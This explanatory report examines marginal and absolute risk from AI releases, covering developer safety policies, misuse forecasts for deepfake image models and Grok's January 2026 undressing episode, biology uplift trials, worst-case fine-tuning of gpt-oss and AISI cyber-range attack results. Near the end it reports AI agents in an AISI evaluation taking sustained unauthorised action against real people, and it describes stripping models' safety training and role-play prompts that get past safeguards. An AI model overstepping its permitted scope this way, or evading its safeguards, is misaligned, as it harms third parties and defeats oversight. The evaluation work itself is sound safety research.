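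People outside the companies would be more likely to notice the sudden fall. OpenAI would have to announce that it was relaxing its safeguards, and a journalist or regulator could ask why. In the gradual case, each release passes the ordinary test, so no company has to use its competitor clause or announce anything.

Williams and colleagues warn of both patterns but give no example of a company that has weakened its safeguards under such a clause. What companies allow themselves to do has changed most clearly since 2023. thezvi concedes that Anthropic's policy led to modestly stronger safeguards in practice over the same years.

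### With so few developers, can one company's part be small?

Critics of the marginal-risk approach point out that there are only three to ten leading developers. Their case is strong when the total risk is high. If the industry creates a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe, one developer's tenth of that is still 1 per cent, which hardly anyone would accept from a single company in another industry.

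They compare AI developers with laboratories that work on dangerous viruses. A laboratory that runs a 1 per cent risk each month of starting a pandemic is unacceptable even if another laboratory is equally careless.

A company that stops may or may not remove its full share of the risk, depending on the harm. Suppose each of ten developers independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 9.6 per cent, and it falls to 8.6 per cent if one developer stops. The critics are right in this case, because the developer that stops removes about a tenth of the total risk.

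If the individual risks are very large, one developer stopping reduces the total only slightly. With three developers that each have a 70 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe, the total risk is 97.3 per cent, and it is still 91 per cent after one of them stops. One developer stopping can also have little effect on misuse, even when the risk is small, because misusers can turn to another model. A company may therefore be right that stopping alone would change little, but that doesn't make the total risk more acceptable, and it strengthens the case for getting all of the companies to stop together.

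The critics also point out that a company can pass a test on each release by taking smaller steps. If its next model would raise the risk by 60 per cent, it could instead release twelve successive versions that each raise it by 4 per cent, with the same overall increase. Limiting each company's monthly increase would close this loophole but leave a larger one, because increases from different companies compound. If ten companies each raise the total risk by 1 per cent a month, it more than triples within a year, although one company alone would have raised it by only 13 per cent.

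### What a single company controls

Companies reply that they control only their own releases. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and writes that what matters to society is "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". It argues that promising to keep its own models below some level of absolute risk, regardless of what other developers did, could leave the world less safe.

This can be true even of a company that cares only about preventing harm. Suppose there are ten equally capable models, and every misuser knows about all of them and can use any one. Protecting one model achieves nothing if the other nine are unprotected, but protecting all ten sharply reduces misuse. Such a company could therefore reasonably promise strong protection on condition that the others provide it too. Anthropic's promise to match competitors that have strong safety measures has roughly this form.

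The reasoning does not work for harms that grow with each user or each model, because one company's restraint reduces the total whatever the others do. Anthropic still applies its conditional promises to models that could automate AI research, where it worries about both misuse and AI systems causing catastrophes by themselves. To justify going ahead with such models, it has to rely on its other claim, that a careful company at the front makes everyone safer through its research and its influence on policy. That may be correct, but it is a claim about benefits that outsiders can't easily test and that Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing.

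Conditional promises also have a practical weakness. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which of its scenarios applies. When it has neither clear evidence that it is ahead nor strong evidence that its competitors are safe, it has no firm duty to delay. If every company adopted the same terms, all could go ahead while each waited for evidence about the others.

A company's restraint may also affect its rivals more than the reply implies. Competitors read each other's policies, and thezvi argues that Anthropic made later coordination between companies and governments harder by going back on its commitments. Strict safeguards can also bring commercial benefits. Williams and colleagues mention customers who will pay for a trustworthy supplier, easier recruitment and a better position when regulation comes. These advantages make restraint less expensive than companies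 sometimes suggest, though it probably still costs them money.

### Fixed baselines, caps and double reporting

A fixed baseline would reveal the gradual rise. Total risk after the last of the seventeen releases is 129 per cent higher than it was before the first. This cumulative change is also far easier to measure than any single step. If the whole increase showed up in misusers' success rate, that rate would rise from 11 to about 25 in 100, and a study with little more than a hundred attempts in each group would probably detect it. A developer could keep an old model and test every new one against it.

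Anthropic uses a fixed date as the baseline for one threshold, which covers novel chemical and biological weapons. For that threshold, it compares a well-resourced team's capabilities to those the team would have in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

However, regulators cannot tell from a fixed baseline which developer should stop. Withholding the seventeenth model would only lower the total from 229 to 218. If regulators blocked any release that took the total more than 25 per cent above the starting level, they would allow the first four models and block the fifth, although it added no larger a percentage than the others. Its developer could fairly complain that earlier companies had used up the allowance. The rule could also block a new model that would draw users away from worse ones.

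A cap on the total directly limits what matters, but someone has to estimate the total and divide it among releases. The estimate requires the number of attempts and the harm of each success, which comparisons between two models' success rates don't provide. Dividing the total into an allowance for each release would make the measurement problem worse. To keep the rise over seventeen releases to 20 per cent, each could add only about 1 per cent, and a study would need roughly a million attempts with each model to detect that. A cap would therefore have to apply to the cumulative change, with periodic reviews of all the leading models together.

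Reporting both kinds of risk is the one remedy a company can adopt immediately on its own. Anthropic already commits to this in the reports it publishes every three to six months. For each threat, it must analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and acknowledge a significant absolute risk even if its own contribution is small. If it concludes that the industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly because of what competitors are doing, it must explain its comparison with them, the benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. When that comparison plays a major role in the decision, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

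These rules make it harder to use a small addition to obscure a high total risk. But Anthropic decides when the industry-wide risk is high and when the comparison plays a major role, and both approving bodies are part of its own governance. Outside review is required only if the trust requests it, or if a report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic could also publish an honest report showing that the total risk is unacceptable and still release the model.

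Such reports would be more useful if all developers compared their results with the same earlier model, since readers could then track the total over time. Enforcing a limit on that total would still require someone with authority over every developer. Anthropic similarly thinks that third parties overseeing all the relevant developers could probably best implement its recommendations for the industry.

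## How large will use and misuse be after release?

A cap on total risk depends on how often people will misuse each model, and a developer has to estimate that before the model has any users. The number of harmful attempts that a release adds is the product of four factors:

people with access × share who try the harmful use × attempts per person × share of attempts that people would not have made with another tool.

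The last factor removes attempts that would have happened anyway. Some of those may now be more likely to succeed, but the success rate per attempt is a separate question from scale.

### Estimating the four factors

Suppose a developer plans to publish the weights of a model that edits photographs, and wants to know how many sexual images of real people the release would add in a year. The figures below are illustrative, but the width of their ranges roughly matches the uncertainty in the evidence.

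| Factor | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with access | 1 million | 30 million | 30 |
| Share who try | 0.05% | 20% | 400 |
| Images per person who tries | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Share that another tool would not have produced | 10% | 90% | 9 |

Downloads of open language models give a range for access. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) compares each new model's downloads with those of the tenth most popular model of similar size at the same age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had about 20 times as many downloads as this benchmark after 180 days. MiniMax M2.1, in the same size class, had dropped to 0.78 times the benchmark after 90 days. Even among prominent releases like these, a developer that knows its model's size can therefore be wrong about its popularity by a factor of about 25.

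The share of people who try to misuse a model varies far more. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied modified versions of two families of open image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux. Versions made to depict real people accounted for 0.05 per cent of monthly downloads for Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face, but 21 per cent of all downloads for Flux on Civitai, a site popular with makers of AI images. These figures measure downloads rather than people, so they only suggest how wide the range could be.

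A few heavy users can determine the average number of attempts per person. Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded deepfake models to Civitai, about half had uploaded one each, while a single user had uploaded 975. The average was 12 models per person. These people were making models rather than images, but image-making is probably just as uneven.

There is almost no data on how many people would have used another tool. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) describes a board on the website 4chan where people request such images and others make them. Even someone with no software therefore has an alternative, but most people might not have looked for it.

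With every factor at its low end, the release adds 100 images a year. With every factor at its high end, it adds 108 million. All four are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction, though. Suppose that each range has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value, that the errors are unrelated, and that the possible values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If r₁ to r₄ are the ratios in the last column, the ratio for the product is then

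10^√[(log₁₀ r₁)² + (log₁₀ r₂)² + (log₁₀ r₃)² + (log₁₀ r₄)²],

or about 2,000. The 90 per cent range becomes roughly 2,300 to 4.6 million images.

The share who try accounts for about 62 per cent of the uncertainty, measured as variance on the logarithmic scale. If the developer learned exactly how many people would have access, the range would narrow only from 2,000-fold to 900-fold, whereas learning the share who would try would narrow it to about 100-fold. A better forecast of user numbers would therefore help much less than a better idea of who the users will be.

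The errors may also be correlated, which would widen the range. If a company adds a button for the model to a popular app, more people have access, more of them try it, each user makes more images, and fewer of them would have found another tool without it.

### When the number of users matters

Bad health advice from chatbots, fraud and sexual images made without consent all grow with the number of users. The mix of users also matters. Deepfake versions of Stable Diffusion made up 8.5 per cent of the downloads studied on Civitai and almost none of those studied on Hugging Face. A developer can use the total number of users to estimate misuse once it has some idea of the rate of misuse among them.

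A major attack, such as one with a biological weapon, depends on a few capable people. Suppose twenty groups in the world want to carry out such an attack and could almost do it without help. A public model is available to all twenty whether it has 1 million users or 100 million, so nearly all of the additional 99 million users are irrelevant to this risk. The developer needs to know how many such groups exist and what they lack. Zhang proposes describing them by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time.

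The number of users matters again if the model helps so much that amateurs could carry out the attack, because the pool of possible attackers then grows from a few groups to some fraction of the public. A developer can't tell which situation it is in without testing how much the model helps people with different levels of skill.

Past experience is also much less informative about rare attacks than about fraud, which happens often enough that a change in its rate would show up within weeks. If these groups attempt an attack once every five years on average, and the attempts are independent, there is a 37 per cent chance that five years will pass without any. A period without attempts after earlier releases is therefore weak evidence that the next release is safe.

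Other harms rise sharply once defenders are overwhelmed. Suppose a platform's moderators can review 10,000 reported images a day. They can keep up with 9,000 reports a day, but at 11,000 the backlog grows by 1,000 a day and reaches 30,000 after a month. Reports have risen by 22 per cent, but victims now wait days instead of hours. The same can happen to teams that repair software flaws if attackers start finding flaws faster than the teams can fix them.

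For these harms, the busiest week matters more than the yearly total, and the developer has to compare it with what defenders can handle. Tse and colleagues include this comparison in their thresholds for open models, under which a release becomes unacceptable when the exposure it creates outpaces what society can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable in one country but not in another, or become acceptable later. They leave the comparison to overall judgement and don't propose a way to measure either the exposure or society's capacity to absorb it.

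### Downloads and modified copies of open models

Nobody can count the users of an open model directly, so researchers mostly rely on downloads from Hugging Face. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 leading language models and put their total downloads at 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times the figure a year earlier. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counted 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models of all kinds between June 2020 and August 2025.

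The two totals look similar, but the researchers counted downloads differently. In Lambert and Brand's data, every request for a model's files counts as a download, although they removed unusual spikes from the earlier figures. Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download of a model per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads.

Download counts can greatly overstate use because some downloads are automated. Longpre and colleagues give the example of a widely used program for running models, which downloads a small model called OPT-125M whenever its developers test their code. Hardly anyone uses OPT-125M for anything else. To reduce this problem, the researchers limit some analyses to downloads within a year of a model's creation.

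Downloads can also understate use, since a company may download a model once and then serve it to millions of customers. Lambert and Brand also looked at OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many hosted models. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, accounted for 27 per cent of the open-model text OpenRouter reported for January 2026, without a comparable number of downloads. Meta's Llama models had 476 million downloads by March 2026, but their reported share on OpenRouter had fallen to zero in August 2025. OpenRouter's figures cover only the ten most-used open models each month, so some people were probably still using Llama there.

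Longpre and colleagues consider OpenRouter too limited in its models and users to be a reliable measure of use. Lambert and Brand find that the available measures of use mostly follow the same trends as downloads. Downloads may be good enough for comparing large model families, but a developer can't use them to predict whether its model will have one million users or ten million.

Counts of modified models give some idea of what people want to do. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports 3,471 language models on Hugging Face from which people had deliberately removed the safety training, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. About 89 appeared each month until autumn 2025, and about 338 a month after that, when removing safety training had become easier. Other people repackaged each model 2.4 times on average, usually to run on an ordinary computer. Three accounts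 made 52 per cent of these copies. Removing an original has little effect because the copies stay online.

The number of such models depends heavily on the definition. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 "uncensored" models, although the study ended earlier. Its count included compressed copies and models that had never had safeguards, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which had more than 19 million downloads. Many developers use this ordinary base model as a starting point, so its downloads are very weak evidence of how many people want to cause harm.

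10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. It classified 411 (25 per cent) as explicitly malicious and the rest as potentially either legitimate or harmful. Most probably have few users, since together they had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, or about seven each. Some services attract more people. Lin and colleagues mention one with a reported 14,000 active users, many of them paying.

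The number of new applications began to increase in mid-2025, months before the surge in uncensored models. 10a Labs attributes the increase mainly to easier installation. A developer forecasting misuse of its open model should therefore ask how soon people will be able to install a modified version easily, as well as how many modified versions there will be.

### Misuse that developers detect on their own servers

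Developers that host their models can look for misuse in the requests they receive. Bengio and colleagues report that companies' security analyses indicate that criminals and groups associated with governments use AI tools in cyber operations. Such analyses are good evidence that a kind of misuse happens, but they are much less useful for estimating how common it is because they cover only the misuse that a company detected.

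Suppose a developer reports that it closed 500 accounts for fraud. That is 1 in 20,000 if it has 10 million active accounts, but 1 in a million if it has 500 million. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, but that total covers the whole industry, so it can't be used to calculate one company's rate. The developer would have to publish how many accounts it has and how many of them it checked.

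The report also leaves out the fraudsters the developer didn't catch. The 500 it caught could be half of a total of 1,000, or 1 per cent of a total of 50,000. If the number of closed accounts doubles the next year, fraud may have doubled or detection may have improved.

Developers could estimate how much misuse they miss with a method that biologists use to count wild animals. Suppose automated filters flag 200 fraudulent accounts, and banks and victims report 150, including 30 that the filters flagged. The filters caught a fifth of the reported accounts, so the 200 they flagged are probably about a fifth of all fraudulent accounts, which would put the total at about 1,000. This estimate is reliable only if the filters and the reports detect accounts independently. Careful fraudsters may avoid both, in which case the true number would be higher.

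Another method is to check a random sample of conversations, including those that no filter flagged. This works well for common misuse but badly for rare misuse. If reviewers check 100,000 conversations and find no attempt to plan a major attack, then at 95 per cent confidence the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. Across a billion conversations, that would be 30,000 attempts.

For open models, Tse and colleagues suggest estimating misuse indirectly from the abuse detected on comparable hosted models. This estimate will probably be too low, because people who expect to be banned have good reason to choose a model that nobody monitors.

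### Deepfake versions of open image models

To measure one kind of misuse, Hawkins and colleagues first collected every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", which in practice meant that it produced realistic images of a particular person. By December 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, with 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. Not all of the people depicted were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

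The researchers then examined the names and descriptions of 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged that 7 per cent of the Stable Diffusion versions and 29 per cent of the Flux versions were meant for deepfakes. Of the deepfake versions, 96 per cent depicted women.

These figures don't measure how many deepfake images people made. Someone can download a model and never use it, or use it to make thousands of images. The researchers didn't generate any images for ethical reasons. They also couldn't see models that people shared privately. Many of the models were probably meant for sexual images, but uploaders had reason to hide this because the sites' rules restricted such content.

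When Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024, it could have predicted the kind of misuse, because people had been sharing deepfake models on Civitai for almost two years. It could also have partly predicted the scale. If deepfake models had made up the same 8.5 per cent of downloads as they did for Stable Diffusion, the Flux versions studied would have had about 290,000 deepfake downloads on Civitai by the end of the year. They had about 722,000, or 2.5 times as many.

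That forecast would have been useful, but it was harder to make than this calculation suggests. The calculation uses Flux's actual total of 3.4 million downloads on Civitai, which nobody knew in August, and a share for Stable Diffusion measured after Flux came out. It also depends on choosing the right website. With Stable Diffusion's share on Hugging Face, the same method predicts fewer than 2,000 deepfake downloads, 400 times too low.

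Stability AI had much less evidence when it released Stable Diffusion in 2022. The kind of abuse was already obvious from Photoshop and face-swapping software, but Civitai opened only in November of that year, and there was no record of what people did with downloadable image generators. The amount of misuse also depended on the websites' later decisions. *404 Media* reported in May 2025, in an article cited by *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), that Civitai had banned content depicting real people. A developer can't know in advance whether or when a website will do this.

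### Grok's image editing in January 2026

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, where users could ask it to alter a photograph and it would post the result publicly. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and many users then asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok made more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

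The journalists estimated that at least 41 per cent of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and people checked some of the results.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group classed 12,995 of them (65 per cent) as sexualised. The same share of about 4.6 million images would be 3 million. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which suggests about 23,000 in total.

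Sampling error explains very little of the difference between 41 and 65 per cent, because the margin of error on the higher figure, from a random sample of 20,000, is less than one percentage point. The group also counted men and children, and included people in underwear or swimwear. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that the group did not examine users' requests, so its total includes invented people as well as altered photographs of real ones. The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on 101 images, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

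Both estimates are much closer to a measure of harm than download counts are, because the images were public. But they don't show how many people made the requests or how many were victims, and they exclude images made privately in Grok's app or on its website. Outsiders also depend on X for data. In *Sexualized images on X*, written for the research organisation AlgorithmWatch, Marsh writes that the problem on X goes far beyond Grok and that X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research.

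Most of these users probably would not have gone to another tool. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest websites for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok produced at least 40 times as many images in nine days, although many of them were milder and an edited photograph isn't equivalent to a video. Other tools were available throughout, but Grok was built into a social network that people already used. A developer that assumed all of these users would otherwise have used those tools would have estimated the added harm at zero.

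The kind of misuse was easy to foresee. *404 Media* had reported in May 2025 that Grok would remove women's clothes in photographs on X. The volume was much harder to predict. A forecast for the nine days to 8 January based on the previous nine would have been too low by a factor of 14, and nobody could have known that Musk's post would set off a craze that week. But xAI could have worked out what would happen if requests rose tenfold, and set in advance a daily number of images at which it would switch the feature off. X did not limit the feature to paying users until 8 January.

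## How much does a model help someone who means harm?

Expected harm also depends on how often attempts succeed, and so on how much the model raises that rate. There is little doubt that it does so for fake sexual images, since anyone can see that the software works. Testers can't let people try to build a biological weapon or attack a company's network, so they have to measure performance on a safer, similar task and judge how far the result applies to the real one.

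### Four kinds of test

The cheapest way to assess how much a model could help someone do harm is a capability test, in which testers give the model questions or short tasks and score its answers, often against those of human experts. In a simulated end-to-end task, the model has to carry out a whole operation, such as breaking into a mock company network, with every step in the right order. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model and compare how many succeed. In a worst-case test, the developer fine-tunes its own model for misuse and then runs capability tests on the result.

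| Design | What a high score shows | What a low score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | The model has knowledge or a skill that the harmful task requires | Whether better prompts, tools or more computing time would have raised the score |
| Simulated end-to-end task | The model can link many steps without human help | Whether a person could have helped it past the step where it stopped |
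| Randomised trial | Access to the model made more people succeed | Whether the trial was too small, or the volunteers too inexperienced with AI, to reveal the help |
| Worst-case test | A skilled attacker could get at least this much from the model | Whether better data or methods would have got more |

Only the randomised trial measures uplift directly. The other three measure the model, so evaluators have to infer how much a person would gain from using it. But a laboratory trial takes months to run and analyse, so its results may apply only to models that their developers have already replaced.

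Zhang adds that each method involves assumptions about the attacker that developers often leave unstated. For example, a trial with students estimates how much a model helps students, which may be very different from how much it helps a state laboratory.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of this kind, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and commented on the design but had no authority over it.

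The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group had the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For the second group, the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search engines.

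Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged their results did not know which group each sample came from.

Before the trial, the researchers chose completion of the three core tasks as the main outcome. Four people with language models completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five without (6.6 per cent).

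Most of the other results slightly favoured the models. In growing cells, the easiest of the three core tasks, 68.8 per cent of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The language-model group also succeeded about six days sooner, and it had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps into which the researchers divided the work.

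Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical analysis. They estimated that access to language models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers put the probability that the models helped at about 86 per cent. They added this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

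### Why the trial neither shows nor rules out important uplift

When planning the study, the researchers assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the language-model group would complete the core tasks. Only nine people did, far fewer than planned. Two more completions in the language-model group would have put it ahead of the internet group.

The researchers calculated that if the models had nearly doubled completion, from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only 36 per cent of the time. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to detect a doubling 80 per cent of the time, based on the standard formula for comparing two success rates.

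The trial is more informative about very large effects. A tenfold increase in success at a typical task is far outside the interval, so the results are evidence against the idea that mid-2025 chatbots could turn students into competent virologists within eight weeks. But the figure of 1.4 applies to a single task. In a project with many tasks, small gains could multiply, or one impossible step could make them worthless.

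The trial also left out obstacles that a real attacker would face. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. Both groups would probably have done worse without these advantages. The effect of the omissions on uplift is less clear, because a model might help a great deal with finding equipment or hardly at all.

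Other features of the study may have held the language-model group back. Its members had only four hours of training with the models, and 40 per cent never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine. In the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and the novices may not have known enough to notice. A trained biologist could discard the bad advice and might gain more from the rest, but would also need less help. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

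The models in the trial are now old. Participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only on day 28. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial shows that high scores on biology tests may translate into little practical help, but a developer releasing a model in late 2026 can't assume that its own model would also raise success by a factor of only 1.4.

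*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured how much language models helped novices with biology tasks done on a computer. Ten people without a scientific background worked through written and multiple-choice tests over two months. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks, typically one each. Studies like this are easier to repeat for each new model because they don't need a laboratory, but they omit the practical work that makes laboratory biology difficult. This study also had even smaller groups.

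### OpenAI trains gpt-oss for misuse

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker who had technical experts, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

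They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, which did not noticeably reduce its abilities. They then trained one version on biology questions, giving it a web browser, and another on hacking competitions in which players break into test systems. Developers of earlier open models had often reported only how reliably the released version refused harmful requests, which is weak evidence of the risk when anyone can retrain the model.

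The biology version improved substantially on many tests, mainly because it no longer refused and had learned to use the browser. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat OpenAI's closed o3 model by one point on one of the company's internal biology tests and scored lower on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" level of biological capability.

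Training the model for hacking made little difference to its performance. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures came from general weaknesses, such as using time poorly and giving up too early, and that the extra training did not fix these. Neither the retrained model nor o3 completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

The researchers also compared the biology version with open models already available. It did about as well as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 on one test and slightly better than DeepSeek's R1 on another. A third test showed no clear difference, and gpt-oss was clearly ahead on a fourth, which OpenAI had newly written. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the biology version scored about 3 to 5 points higher than R1 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological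 capability. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the model did not reach the High level in biology, chemistry or hacking.

OpenAI retrained gpt-oss for misuse but not the rival models. This probably exaggerates the lead of gpt-oss, since an attacker could have improved the other models too, which strengthens the case that the release added little. The study is less convincing as a measure of the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited training data and simple tools, and that they might have achieved more with a different method, such as restoring the dangerous biology texts they had filtered out of the original training data.

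The study also did not measure how much the retrained model helps a person. Hong and colleagues tested people, but with ordinary commercial models. Neither study tested novices using a model that an expert had retrained for harm, although a novice who means harm could easily use such a model once someone shares it.

### The assessment of Inkling

The AI company Thinking Machines Lab published the weights of its model Inkling in July 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains that the company's main question was whether publication would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The company ran its own tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking and other misuse, and fine-tuned the model to find its worst-case capabilities. Four outside organisations also tested the model before release, including FAR.AI, which tried to draw out dangerous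 knowledge of weapons and hacking.

In its *Inkling Model Card* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. It also considered whether the model's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make existing dangerous capabilities easier to use. A comparison of test scores can miss such effects. One remaining weakness is that the model sometimes answers harmful requests phrased indirectly or as role-play, which the company considers normal for an open model.

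The company's conclusion is plausible because Inkling was not the strongest open model. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, it scored 63.8 per cent, compared with 82.7 per cent for GLM-5.2, an open model from China. These scores are only indirect evidence about hacking, and they provide no evidence about biology.

The standard of "no material addition" also allowed much more in July 2026 than a year earlier, because OpenAI had compared gpt-oss with the open models of mid-2025, while Thinking Machines Lab compared Inkling with models such as GLM-5.2. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that the risk allowed this way could gradually rise, and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

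### Simulated attacks on a company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks with deliberate weaknesses. One of them, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and works without human help. It can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes.

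AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack in April 2026. The table also includes results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, and from two assessments published in July.

| Model | Weights | Reported in 2026 | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
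| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | April | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Closed | April | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Closed | May | – | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | May | – | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | July | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July | 17 | 1 |

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together. They reported that the best American models now reached 28.5 steps on average, and that the two most reliable completed the attack in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI's list of posts up to 26 October 2026 includes no newer range result.

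Someone who has already got into a small, poorly defended network could therefore use one of these models to take over the rest. The results can't show how often this would work against a well-defended company, because the simulated network has no staff or software responding to attacks, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers made sure the attack could be completed.

Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Kimi K3's one success is compatible with a true rate from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, and GPT-5.5's three successes are compatible with a rate from 7 to 65 per cent, so we can't tell from the number of complete attacks which of the two is better. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it also counts partial progress, and on that measure the gap between Kimi K3 and the best closed models is large.

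Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 in 10 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 65 per cent. A full run on the range costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On a real network, though, failed attempts may alert the defenders. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their retrained gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three-quarters of the professional-level hacking exercises. They thought this might be practical for an attacker searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter one trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

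AISI also used its tests to estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones. GLM-5.2 did about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and about as well on the range as one released nearly seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If it stays this short, withholding the weights of a leading model gives defenders about an extra half year. But AISI warns that open models may not repeat the latest jump in closed models' abilities.

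AISI is building cyber ranges with active defences. More realistic tests like these would give better evidence, but testing can cause harm. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in one of its routine hacking evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

### Tests that are too easy or too hard

A test stops being useful for comparison once the best models solve nearly all of it, which researchers call saturation. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that every leading model had solved all of AISI's basic hacking tasks since at least February 2026. On six longer tasks, which AISI estimated would take an expert at least eight hours, Mythos Preview succeeded every time. AISI can therefore tell that Mythos Preview handles tasks of this length, but not how much longer a task must be before the model fails.

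A test that is too easy can make marginal risk look smaller than it is. Suppose an existing open model scores 98 out of 100 on a test of dangerous knowledge and a new one scores 99. The developer might report that the release adds almost no risk, even if the new model can also solve far harder problems that the test doesn't include. A test that is too hard also hides differences between models. When o3 and every version of gpt-oss scored zero on OpenAI's simulated networks, this showed that they all lacked an important ability, but not which was closest to having it.

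A developer that wants to claim a small marginal risk needs tests on which the best existing model gets some tasks right and some wrong. It should also publish the scores, so that others can check whether the tests could have shown a difference between the models.

### Getting a model to show what it can do

A model's score depends partly on how hard the testers try to bring out its abilities, which researchers call elicitation. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on each of its short hacking tasks so that it can compare results over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under the limit, and it also solved the sixth every time once the limit was removed. On the ranges, where the limit was 40 times higher, models were still improving when they reached it.

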